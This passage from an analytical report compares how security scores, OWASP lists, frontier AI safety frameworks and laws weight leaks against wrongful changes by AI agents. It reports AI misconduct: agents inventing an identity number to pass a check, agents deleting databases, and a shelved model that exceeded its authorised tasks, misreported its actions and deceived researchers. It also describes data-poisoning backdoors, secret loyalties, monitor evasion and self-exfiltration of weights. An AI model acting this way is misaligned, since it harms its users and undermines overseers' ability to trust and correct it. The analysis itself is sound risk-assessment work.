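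The finding still helps in deciding where to ask for approval. State-changing steps made up only 14% to 18% of all steps, so asking before each one interrupts about one step in six. Cuadron and colleagues combined these requests, which a simulated customer approved, with reminders of the rules and a shorter context. This raised Qwen3-Thinking's completion of the shop tasks by about 11%.

Blocking an agent's wrong actions doesn't necessarily get the task done properly. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) added a checker to two small open models on the same benchmark, τ-bench. The checker stopped up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of the tasks without a violation. Some runs ended with the right database and counted as successes under τ-bench's scoring, even though the agent had invented a customer's identity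 number to get past the identity check.

### Severity and repair

An attack success rate measures how often attacks succeed but not how much harm they cause. In the 2026 competition, marking an email as read and inserting a backdoor into a company's software each counted as one success. In the 2025 competition, one success could be a leak of another patient's medical records. If an agent complies with 37% of attempts at forbidden actions and 30% of attempts at leaks, the leaks could still cause most of the harm.

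The consequences of a leak are particularly hard to simulate. A test can establish most of what matters about a deletion by checking whether the file is gone. It can also check whether a file reached an outside address, but the harm depends on what the recipient does next, which the test doesn't simulate. *SABER* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that shares its name with Cuadron and colleagues' system, replaces the internet with simulated services so that nothing really leaks. The paper acknowledges that this limits its measurement of later effects.

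Few tests measure whether an agent's mistakes can be undone. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found rollback to be the rarest capability among those it identified. It also notes that τ-bench and a similar benchmark, AppWorld, check whether an action was correct but not whether anyone could trace and undo a wrong one.

One exception is *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests what agents do when a confirmation gets lost. Suppose an agent renews a subscription and the payment goes through, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. If the agent assumes the payment failed and tries again, it will charge the customer twice.

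Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of the tasks when nothing went wrong. When the confirmation was lost, they recovered in only 46.7% of the tasks they could otherwise do. With simple retries, 53.3% of runs repeated an action that had already taken effect. The best remedy was outside the model, and involved giving each request a unique key so that the server could recognize and ignore repeats. This raised recovery from 40% to 100% for the subscription and from 65% to 100% for a wire transfer, but it didn't help where the server didn't support such keys.

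*UndoBench* tests whether an agent can avoid a second mistake after a network fault, but not whether an owner can recover from the first. In Wang and colleagues' reconstruction of the Replit incident, the code likewise records harm as soon as the rows are deleted, although a rollback restored them in the real incident.

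## How security scores and agent risk lists weight the three properties

Many companies use published scores and lists to decide what to protect first. If specialists believed that integrity mattered more than confidentiality, we would expect these scores and lists to give it more weight or a higher rank, but they mostly don't. The usual scores weight the two equally, and the best-known ranked list of risks puts leaks one place above wrongful actions.

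### Three ratings, one result

A federal agency that applies FIPS 199 rates each kind of information it holds separately for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The rating is low if losing that property would have a limited effect on individuals or on the agency's work or assets. It is moderate if the effect would be serious, and high if it would be severe or catastrophic. A hospital that used this method for its archive of former patients might rate confidentiality high, integrity moderate and availability low. A firm with a share-trading agent might rate its trading records low for confidentiality, high for integrity and moderate for availability.

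When a system holds several kinds of information, the agency takes the highest rating for each property. The key that lets the agent trade would therefore raise the trading system's confidentiality rating to high as well. A companion standard, FIPS 200, then gives the whole system the highest of its three ratings, and this overall rating determines which set of safeguards the agency starts from. The archive and the trading system are both rated high, although the archive mainly needs secrecy and the trading system mainly needs correct orders, so an owner should keep the three separate ratings.

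The method lets an agency mark confidentiality as "not applicable" for public information, but always requires it to rate integrity and availability. A public web page has no secrets, yet somebody can still falsify it or take it down. Integrity therefore applies to more information than confidentiality does, but that doesn't mean that losing integrity is worse when both are at stake.

### Two flaws with the same score

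The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives a flaw in software a severity from 0 to 10. Version 3.1 is still in wide use, and NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives its arithmetic. For a flaw whose damage stays within one system, the score is the sum of two parts, up to a maximum of 10, rounded up to one decimal place:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × route × complexity × privileges × user's help

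C, I and A represent the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0 for no loss, 0.22 for a low loss and 0.56 for a high loss. The other four numbers are higher when the flaw is easier to exploit.

Suppose the online pharmacy's website has two flaws. One lets anyone on the internet copy all customers' medical files, and the other lets anyone alter them. Both are as easy to exploit as a flaw can be, so exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. For the leak, C is 0.56 and the other two losses are 0, which gives an impact of 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60. For the alteration, I is 0.56 instead, so the impact is again 3.60 and both flaws score 7.5.

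Swapping the confidentiality and integrity ratings never changes the score, because the formula combines them by multiplication. A second kind of loss adds less to the score than the first. A flaw that lets an attacker both copy and alter a website's data scores 9.1, and one that also lets the attacker take the website down scores 9.8.

Deletion is less clear-cut because CVSS treats damage to data as a loss of integrity, and counts a loss of availability only when the service itself stops. If the shop keeps running after its medical files are deleted, the deletion scores 7.5, the same as leaking them. If the website crashes without the files, the deletion scores 9.1. As with the incident counts, how an assessor classifies a deletion can decide whether it looks worse than a leak.

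"High" is the top rating for each property, so copying all of a pharmacy's medical files and copying all of a bakery's flour orders can both count as 0.56. Specialists set the equal weights by judgement, not by measuring harm. NIST studied the equation's accuracy, but it did so by comparing the equation with the expert opinion of the people who maintain CVSS.

### Weights that the owner can set

CVSS lets owners change the equal weights by setting the requirement for each property to low, medium or high, which multiplies that property's loss by 0.5, 1 or 1.5. In the table, each owner gives one property a high requirement and the other a low one.

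| Flaw | Standard score | Owner who puts secrecy first | Owner who puts integrity first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anybody can copy the files | 7.5 | 9.3 | 5.7 |
| Anybody can alter the files | 7.5 | 5.7 | 9.3 |

For the owner who puts integrity first, the altering flaw has an impact of 6.42 × 0.56 × 1.5 = 5.39. Adding 3.89 for exploitability gives 9.28, which rounds up to 9.3. The gap of 3.6 points is large enough to change which flaw a company repairs first. The same two settings would suit the hospital's archive and the trading agent, but with the values swapped.

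HackerOne runs reward programmes for people who report security flaws. Its guide, *CVSS 3.0*, describes the company's own version of the formula, which has a fourth setting, "None", that multiplies the loss by zero. If a customer chose "None" for confidentiality, a flaw that only leaked data would get an impact score of zero.

The weights that owners set in CVSS have little effect on the scores of the worst flaws. CVSS caps the part of its impact formula that combines the three losses at 0.915, which is almost exactly what a flaw reaches when all three are high. A complete takeover therefore scores 9.8 whether the owner puts confidentiality or integrity first. Controlling an agent with an unrestricted shell often gives an attacker a complete takeover, so the weights are least useful for these agents, which are the ones people worry about most.

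### Version 4.0, and the missing measure of repair

FIRST, the US non-profit that owns CVSS, replaced the formula with a table in version 4.0, released in 2023. Experts ranked 270 groups of flaws by severity, and small adjustments separate the flaws within each group. The pharmacy's two flaws now score 8.7 each, so confidentiality and integrity still have equal weight.

Availability now counts for slightly less than it did. A flaw that compromises both confidentiality and integrity falls into a more severe group than one that compromises integrity and availability, so a deletion that also stops a service no longer scores as high as a leak combined with an alteration.

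CVSS 4.0 also separates damage to the flawed system from damage to other systems connected to it. This suits agents, which usually do their damage in other systems. If that damage could injure somebody, the owner can rate a loss of integrity or availability there as "Safety", which ranks above "High", but confidentiality has no such rating. This is the clearest preference for integrity in CVSS. It makes sense for a pump or a car but is less convincing as a general rule, because a leaked address can also get a person killed if a violent former partner is looking for them.

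None of these scores counts whether the owner can undo the damage. Someone rating a loss under FIPS 199 may consider whether the damage can be repaired when choosing between moderate and high, but doesn't record that separately. CVSS 3.1 has an optional factor called "Remediation Level", but it covers only whether a fix for the flaw exists, and fixing the flaw doesn't restore lost files.

FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) lists "Recovery" among six supplemental metrics. An assessor can record that a system recovers automatically, recovers with a person's help or cannot recover. However, under FIRST's specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, supplemental metrics do not change the final score. Recovery also describes whether a service comes back after an attack, so it would not capture a leak of every medical file from a website that kept running, although such a leak is the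 hardest kind of damage to repair.

### A score made for agents

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, is developing a score for agents called AIVSS. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the current version to 19 March 2026. OWASP starts from a flaw's CVSS 4.0 score and adds an uplift for what the agent can do:

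Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (F ÷ 10) × T

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × M

T depends on whether anybody has exploited the flaw. It is 1 for a flaw under attack, 0.97 for one that somebody has shown to work, and 0.5 for a theoretical one. M is 1 if the owner has weak safeguards or none, 0.83 for partial safeguards and 0.67 for strong ones. F is the sum of ten factors, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1. The two that matter most for wrongful actions are these:

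| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | The agent acts alone only in non-critical or isolated work | The agent acts alone in live or critical systems |
| Tools | Read-only tools, or none | Reading and writing within tight limits | Broad, powerful tools, such as control of a cloud account |

The other eight cover natural-language direction of the agent, its awareness of its surroundings, unpredictability, opacity, memory, changes of identity, work with other agents and the ability to modify itself. None of them concerns whether damage can be repaired. OWASP describes an agent that misreads a request to clear a cache as an order to delete the root directory, and calls the loss irreversible. However, an irreversible deletion gets the same uplift as one the owner can reverse in a minute.

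Suppose the pharmacy's agent answers customers' messages and manages their files. One flaw lets any customer make it send out all the medical files, and another lets any customer make it delete them all while the shop keeps running. Both score 8.7 on CVSS 4.0. The agent gets 1 each for autonomy, tools and language, 0.5 each for awareness, unpredictability, opacity and memory, and 0 for the rest, so F is 5. The uplift is (10 − 8.7) × 0.5 × 0.97 = 0.63, which raises both scores to 9.3.

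| Method | Leaking all the medical files | Deleting all the medical files |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS 3.1 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| CVSS 4.0 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| AIVSS, same agent | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| AIVSS, if the leaking agent has only read-only tools | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| AIVSS, if a tested backup counts as a strong safeguard | 9.3 | 6.3 |

The fourth row shows the only case in which the formula gives integrity more weight. An agent with read-only tools gets 0 for tools, although its replies can still reveal whatever it reads. The difference is only 0.1, and both scores are in the "critical" severity band, which starts at 9.0. OWASP advises treating scores in the same band as equal.

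The last row uses a lower M, which OWASP allows for safeguards that the owner has validated and that reduce a flaw's impact. A backup that the agent can't delete, and that the pharmacy regularly restores as a test, could reasonably qualify. It would lower the deletion to "medium" and leave the leak at "critical", which makes sense because the pharmacy could restore the deleted data but couldn't undo the leak. But an assessor who counted only filters and approvals as safeguards would score the two flaws the same.

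AIVSS also becomes less informative as agents become more powerful, because the uplift fills more of the gap between the CVSS score and 10. If F is 9 and T is 0.97, a flaw with a CVSS score of 4 ends up at 9.2 and one with a score of 9 ends up at 9.9, so both are critical. The score then mostly reflects the danger of the agent and hardly distinguishes between kinds of damage. This is partly deliberate, since OWASP recommends restricting the agent's tools and autonomy before working on the flaw when the uplift is much larger than the original score.

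### How OWASP fills in its own examples

A formula with equal weights can still rank one property above another if assessors enter more damage to it. OWASP works through one example for each of its ten core risks. For each example, the table counts the highest loss of each property, whether in the agent's own system or a connected one.

| Property | Examples with a high loss | Examples with any loss |
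|---|---|---|
| Integrity | 8 | 10 |
| Availability | 6 | 7 |
| Confidentiality | 5 | 7 |

Integrity suffers more than confidentiality in four of the ten AIVSS risks, and less in none. AIVSS therefore evidently assumes that agents will damage integrity most often, although it gives integrity no extra weight.

Some of the ratings are debatable. In the example on memory, a disgruntled employee plants false material in the documents that a public relations agent relies on, and the agent leaks internal company data. OWASP rates the loss of integrity high and the loss of confidentiality low because it treats the leak as incidental to the corruption. But the leak is the harm the example describes. If the example were classified by its result, it would be mainly a confidentiality failure, and integrity's lead in the table would shrink.

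In another example, OWASP rates missing logs as a low loss of integrity because the system still works, which gives a CVSS score of 5.3. That seems too low for an agent that edits records, since staff need the log to find out which records it damaged. The uplift raises the final score to 8.3, mostly because the agents in the example are autonomous and opaque and have broad tools.

OWASP ranks its core risks by severity, as judged by experts, with tool misuse first and manipulation of the agent's goals last. However, the list ranks causes, most of which can lead to either a leak or a wrongful change.

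### One list that ranks and one that mostly doesn't

OWASP is better known for its lists of ten risks. It published the latest list for language-model applications in August 2026 and the first list for agents in December 2025. The table follows the order in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* for the language-model list and the order in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) for the agent list. The properties classify each risk by its likely result and do not come from OWASP.

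| No. | Language-model applications | Property | Agentic applications | Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Any | Hijacking of the agent's goal | Any |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Confidentiality | Tool misuse | Mostly integrity |
| 3 | Excessive agency | Mostly integrity | Abuse of identity and privileges | Any |
| 4 | Supply chain | Any | Supply chain | Any |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Integrity | Unexpected code execution | Any |
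| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Mostly availability | Poisoning of memory and context | Integrity |
| 7 | Misinformation | Integrity | Insecure messages between agents | Mostly integrity |
| 8 | Exposure of hidden context | Confidentiality | Cascading failures | Integrity, availability |
| 9 | Weaknesses in document search | Confidentiality, integrity | Exploitation of people's trust | Mostly integrity |
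| 10 | Improper handling of output | Any | Rogue agents | Any |

The list for applications has two entries about leaks, while the list for agents has none. This is probably the best evidence in any of these frameworks that specialists shift their attention towards wrongful actions once a model can act. The agent list still covers leaks, but only as a possible result of several entries. The launch post's example of a hijacked goal is EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft's assistant, while its example of a rogue agent is the one that deleted Replit's database.

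The post numbers the agentic risks but gives no votes or severity ratings to justify the order. Kumar and colleagues assigned at least one of the ten risks to each of the 451 records in their registry that fell within the list's scope. Because the categories overlap, many records can fit several risks, so the researchers decline to use the counts as a measure of risk. The same caution applies to counting entries by property.

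OWASP's list for applications does rank its entries. Excessive agency, meaning that an application has more tools, permissions or independence than it needs, rose from sixth in 2025 to third in 2026. Disclosure of sensitive information stayed second. OWASP therefore still ranked leaks above wrongful actions, even after a year in which agents spread quickly.

### Votes and recorded flaws

According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an account of the list by the security company Invicti, a vote by practitioners made up three-quarters of the ranking. Incident data, which OWASP used for the first time, made up the rest. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents and could classify 6,639 of them.

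Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the practitioner vote but near the top in the data, the largest gap between the two. It was once mainly a problem of people believing confident wrong answers, but an agent can act on a wrong answer before anyone reads it. If OWASP had given the data more weight, another integrity entry would have been high on the list.

Prompt injection, by contrast, came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on the data alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that companies work hard to stop injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. This may be true, and it would fit the rarity of prompt injection among Wang and colleagues' real-world cases. But the same reasoning could explain a low count for any risk that people already worry about, and OWASP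 would need evidence of blocked attacks to confirm its explanation.

According to Invicti, the "incidents" in OWASP's data came from public vulnerability databases, which mostly contain flaws that somebody found and reported. In Kumar and colleagues' full registry, only 2 of the 199 flaws reported to a vendor had led to realized harm. OWASP's data therefore show which weaknesses people find in these applications, but they can't show whether leaks or wrongful changes hurt more people.

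Sources disagree about where the vote and the data match best. In the announcement by the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says the two agree most clearly on excessive agency. Zenity supports the project and has a commercial reason to emphasise agents. Invicti reports that the vote and the data fully agree only on disclosure, and Infosecurity Magazine also describes a close match on that entry. The evidence for ranking disclosure second looks at least as strong as the evidence for ranking excessive agency third.

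Disclosure's narrow lead depends on how OWASP divided the risks. OWASP spreads wrongful actions and false results across its entries for excessive agency, poisoning and misinformation, but puts most leaks under one entry. If it merged excessive agency with misinformation, the combined entry might well outrank disclosure. The survey for Token Security split integrity failures in a similar way.

### Catalogues of attacks

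NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning matches the three properties more closely. As OWASP summarises it, the taxonomy sorts attacks by the kind of system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. For generative AI, the attacker's goals are to disrupt availability, violate integrity, compromise privacy or enable misuse, and NIST does not rank them.

Apostol Vassilev, who leads NIST's work on adversarial AI, sat on the review board for OWASP's agentic list, and Sotiropoulos presented the list in slides that NIST hosts. Those slides, too, organize risks by mechanism rather than by property.

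MITRE ATLAS, a companion to the ATT&CK catalogue, describes the tactics and techniques used to attack AI systems and includes case studies. It lists data theft under the tactic "Exfiltration", and altering, destroying or interrupting systems and data under "Impact". ATLAS therefore separates leaks from other damage more clearly than it separates integrity from availability, and it doesn't rank the tactics.

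Both catalogues are about attackers, so a company could defend against every technique in ATLAS and still lose its database to an agent's mistake.

A survey of weaknesses in language models by Hashemi Natanzi and Tang makes more allowance for accidents. They add safety, privacy, fairness, accountability and agency control to the three properties, again without assigning weights. They place rollback under accountability, alongside keeping records and assigning responsibility, which is sensible because repair depends on reliable records.

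### Government advice on agents

On 1 May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and other agencies published joint guidance on agentic AI. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, lists itself, the National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom as the other contributors. According to the summary *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026), the guidance advises organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

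"Sensitive data" mainly concerns confidentiality, and "critical systems" mainly concerns integrity and availability. The agencies warn about both in the same sentence and don't prioritize either. According to *CISA and ASD's ACSC Publish Joint Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, the agencies recommend starting with lower-risk tasks and expanding gradually. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since simplifying or dropping the task may be safer.

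This advice avoids having to rank the three properties by keeping agents away from anything whose loss would be serious. It suits an organisation still deciding where to begin. Taken literally, it would rule out both the agent in the hospital's archive and the one that trades shares. It also doesn't help the owners of such agents choose between protecting the files and protecting the orders when they can't do both well.

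## How frontier safety frameworks and laws weight theft, tampering and harmful action

Companies that build the most capable AI models can hardly follow that advice, because their own agents work inside company systems, close to the model weights. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework that describes the dangers the company tests its models for and the protections it promises. These frameworks, and recent laws in the EU and California, cover three dangers relevant to the ranking. A thief may copy the weights, which is a loss of confidentiality. Someone may tamper with the weights, the training data or the company's code, which is a loss of integrity. The model itself may also act harmfully, which can lead to a leak, a wrongful change or both.

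The frameworks are about disasters. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), harm counts as severe only if thousands of people are killed or gravely injured, or the economy loses hundreds of billions of dollars. The weekend that PocketOS lost falls far below that threshold, so a car rental firm can't simply copy a framework's priorities.

### Why weight theft ranks high

In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) began matching security levels to what a model can do, to show where it most needs to prevent anyone from copying the weights out of the company (exfiltration). The levels come from RAND, a US research institute. RAND's scale runs from level 1, which should stop amateurs, to level 5, which should withstand the most capable states.

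The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is 3.1, from April. According to an outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, this version raises the standard for misuse risks to a new level, 2+, which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The analysis welcomes this change but criticises the framework for still relying on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

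Weights get this attention because whoever steals them can remove most of the safeguards, as ConductAtlas explains in a summary of the framework. OpenAI's safeguards against malicious users include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring what people do with it, and restricting who may use it. Monitoring and restrictions work only while the model runs on the company's servers, so a thief who runs it elsewhere escapes both. The trained refusals come with the weights, but the thief can train them away, and the company can't recall the stolen copy.

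Stolen weights therefore resemble a stolen password that nobody can change. The theft hurts only the company, and the wider harm comes from what the thief does with the model. This counts against the claim that integrity failures precede leaks, because here the leak comes first and makes the later wrongful actions possible.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) relied on AI Safety Levels, sets of technical and operational measures that grew stricter as models became more capable. The level 3 security standard aimed to keep most attackers from stealing the weights. In the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the main sections cover recommendations for the whole industry, a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports, with rules for outside review. The safety levels appear only in an appendix of notes. Readers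 could check a fixed level fairly easily, because the company either met it or didn't. A risk report can describe the real situation better, but readers depend more on the company's judgement and on its reviewers.

OpenAI grades model capabilities as High or Critical, but it doesn't grade security separately for theft and tampering. A High rating in any of the three categories it tracks (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) calls for the same list of security controls. The 2025 framework gave no list for Critical and required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified one.

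### A tampered model that people trust

Many of the controls on that list protect against tampering. Employees get only the access their jobs require, and their duties are separated, as Clark and Wilson recommended for business accounting. More than one person must approve a change to critical infrastructure. The company also records changes, has procedures for restoring an earlier state, and vets its suppliers and software libraries.

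OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in 2026 to meet laws in California and the EU. In it, the company promises to maintain the "confidentiality, integrity, and availability" of its critical assets, but its specific measures focus more on confidentiality. OpenAI encrypts the weights, limits how fast anyone can query unreleased models, and restricts outgoing traffic from the environments where models run. Other measures, such as detailed logs and approval by several people, help against both theft and sabotage.

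*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives reasons to take sabotage more seriously. It describes secret loyalties, where someone with enough influence over a model's training could make the model serve them while it appears to serve everyone. An army or ministry might then deploy the model without knowing about the loyalty. If the model also helped train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

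Nobody has found such a loyalty in a model on sale, but simpler tampering can require little poisoned data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) reports that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off. This held for every size of model trained in the study, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. An attacker therefore may not need to control any fixed share of the training data. However, the backdoor only made the models produce gibberish. A secret loyalty is probably much harder to plant, because it would have to guide a model's choices in many situations without showing up in tests.

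Tampering is easier to undo than theft, at least in principle. The company can withdraw the model and go back to a clean version. But the conditions for undoing any other wrongful change apply here too, and a backdoor can fail all of them:

- A backdoor that waits for a rare phrase may stay unnoticed for as long as the model is in use.
- If the poison was in the training data, every saved version may contain it, so the company would have to train the model again.
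- Logs show who changed a file, but poisoned text from a public website can enter the training data with no suspicious change to record.
- Customers may already have acted on the model's answers or installed code that it wrote.

A company can detect tampering with a finished model by computing a hash of its weights, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single number. This common protection for files helps only partly. It wouldn't reveal poisoned training data, because the model would already be compromised when the company computed the hash.

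Theft seems worse than tampering where the model's abilities are the danger, as with help in making a biological weapon, because one copy in the wrong hands may be enough. The thief still has to find computers to run the copy, however, and the owner's version keeps working properly. Tampering seems worse where many institutions depend on one model, because customers trust the tampered model and the owner runs it, so the saboteur needs no computers. The most capable models have dangerous abilities and many institutions depending on them, so it is hard to justify setting graded levels of protection against theft while leaving tampering to a general list of good practices.

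A practical excuse for giving theft more weight than tampering is that defences against theft are easier to test. A company can state which kinds of attacker its defences should keep out and then hire people to try to get in, but no comparable test can rule out a hidden loyalty in a model. For companies that publish their weights, theft of a released model hardly matters, and tampering is the larger concern.

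### What the model itself may do

Under its rules on harmful action, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five conditions. One is that the harm is "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it at once or that there is no feasible way to remedy it. Unlike the usual severity scores, this condition depends partly on whether the harm can be repaired, although harm that people feel at once meets it even if it could be repaired later.

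At the High level, cybersecurity is the only one of OpenAI's three tracked capabilities that specifically requires safeguards against a misaligned model before the company uses it internally on a large scale. A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developer didn't intend. If it is good at hacking and can work alone for long periods, it might get round the sandboxes and monitors. OpenAI writes that this could "compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks". This is a strong argument for protecting the integrity of the controls first, since every other safeguard relies on them, including those that keep the weights secret.

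Some of the possible safeguards OpenAI lists would suit much smaller companies, such as human approval of an agent's actions, limited credentials and restricted access to files. It also suggests logging every action in a database that nobody can edit, so that monitors can look for harm afterwards.

OpenAI's governance framework adds three tiers for loss of control. A model in tier 1 can finish well-defined coding tasks and deceives only in narrow tests. In tier 2 it does the work of an expert and can evade several methods of detection. One example is a model that inserts hidden vulnerabilities that survive expert review. In tier 3 it outperforms the best experts, and monitors can't reliably rule out that it is escaping control. OpenAI thus grades tampering by its own models, although its rules on tampering by outsiders have no grades. It calls most of the scale exploratory, and the tiers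 measure what a model could do, not how often it does it.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed a gap in these rules. The agents ran on experimental models, but the governance framework applies to OpenAI's released models and only in some cases to those it uses internally. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published that August, OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused its monitoring on the runs it thought most dangerous and hadn't covered every training run and test in which a model used tools.

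OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. It now requires monitoring of all such training and testing for models above a certain capability. The new monitors check for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards, and none of these takes priority over the others. They use roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity they monitor. OpenAI also said it would revise the Preparedness Framework.

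The monitors should issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. That is fast enough to interrupt an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days, but not a deletion like PocketOS's, which took nine seconds. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), which reports on OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Even that is too slow to stop a single destructive command or an email with the wrong attachment, which only limits on the model's tools can prevent.

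### The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved. It was due in October in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, and was meant to handle more complex tasks with less human help. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), retelling a Wall Street Journal report, quotes OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of the company's standards.

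Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within its authorised tasks, and the other tested whether it correctly reported what it had done. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, adds that the model tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

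Both evaluations matter for integrity, because going beyond authorised tasks is close to the definition of a wrongful action, and a false report can hide the damage until it is too late to repair. Replit's agent had failed in both ways.

OpenAI didn't release GPT-6 Astra's successor because of the model's conduct, and its power alone can't explain the decision. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models at that level, yet it released that model with stronger safeguards the same month.

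The case shows that a leading company will give up a launch over wrongful actions. OpenAI didn't have to choose between preventing those actions and preventing leaks, so the case isn't evidence that it ranks the actions above leaks. A model that opens an app without permission may read private messages there or change something, and the reports don't specify which happened or how often.

### What companies have to report

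Laws leave less to a company's discretion, but their coverage varies widely. The broadest is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which in article 4 defines a personal data breach as a breach of security leading to "accidental or unlawful destruction, loss, alteration", or to unauthorised disclosure or access. Wrongful changes and deletions therefore count as much as leaks, whether deletion is classed as a failure of integrity or of availability. A company must notify the regulator within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk.

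If a European pharmacy's agent entered wrong quantities in patients' orders, the pharmacy might have to report the error under the GDPR, even if nobody outside saw the data. The GDPR's definition of a personal data breach includes accidental alteration, so no attacker is needed. But the definition also requires a breach of security, and a company might argue that a mistake by an agent with proper access isn't one. The GDPR protects only personal data, so a firm whose agent wiped its source code would have nothing to report under it.

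The EU's AI Act puts more emphasis on integrity. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants or help run a power grid, to withstand attempts by outsiders "to alter their use, outputs or performance". The attacks it lists include the poisoning of training data and models. Attacks on confidentiality appear only in that list. The article also requires resilience against accidental errors and faults, and mentions backups as one way to achieve it.

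The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the EU AI Act in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Most coding agents don't fall into either group, so these duties wouldn't have covered the agents that deleted databases in the Replit and PocketOS incidents.

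The Act's reporting rules depend on the harm an incident causes. A serious incident is one that leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a violation of laws that protect fundamental rights, or "a serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. A leak of medical records could count as a violation of rights, while the deletion of a database would count only if it caused serious harm to property or to people.

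"Irreversible" is an odd word for infrastructure disruptions. Engineers can nearly always restore power after a blackout, so a strict reading would exclude most blackouts, however long they last. A two-day blackout that killed hospital patients would still count as a serious incident because of the deaths. The word makes more sense as a label for the most urgent cases, since companies have two days to report an irreversible disruption, ten to report a death and 15 to report most other serious incidents.

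Since August 2025, the Act has separately required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately and to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice gives the details. Companies that sign it promise a "state-of-the-art" safety framework. The code defines "state-of-the-art" as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice" (quoted in METR, 2025).

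The code's security goals concentrate on unauthorised access, unauthorised release and theft of the model. The code also asks companies to guard against sabotage by insiders, including the models themselves. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if no one has been hurt. The code explicitly includes "(self-)exfiltration of model weights" among these breaches, which covers a model that copies itself out.

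California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives theft and tampering equal weight. Large developers must publish how they protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer" (*What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*). The law's list of critical safety incidents begins with unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of the weights (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models*, 2025). According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), such an incident counts only if it results in "death or bodily injury", and the same condition applies to loss of control over a model.

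That condition is well suited to tampering with a model that controls machines but poorly suited to theft. A thief may need months to do anything harmful with stolen weights, and the developer may never learn that an injury was connected to them. Under SB 53, a company could have its most dangerous model stolen and have no duty to report this as a theft until somebody was hurt. The EU's code is more sensible here, because a warning about stolen weights is most useful before anybody uses them.

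| Rules | Does a leak count by itself? | Does a wrongful change count by itself? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Yes, if it exposes personal data and puts people at risk | Yes, on the same terms | 72 hours |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Only if it violates protected rights or causes other serious harm | Only if it causes serious harm, a violation of rights or irreversible disruption | 2 to 15 days |
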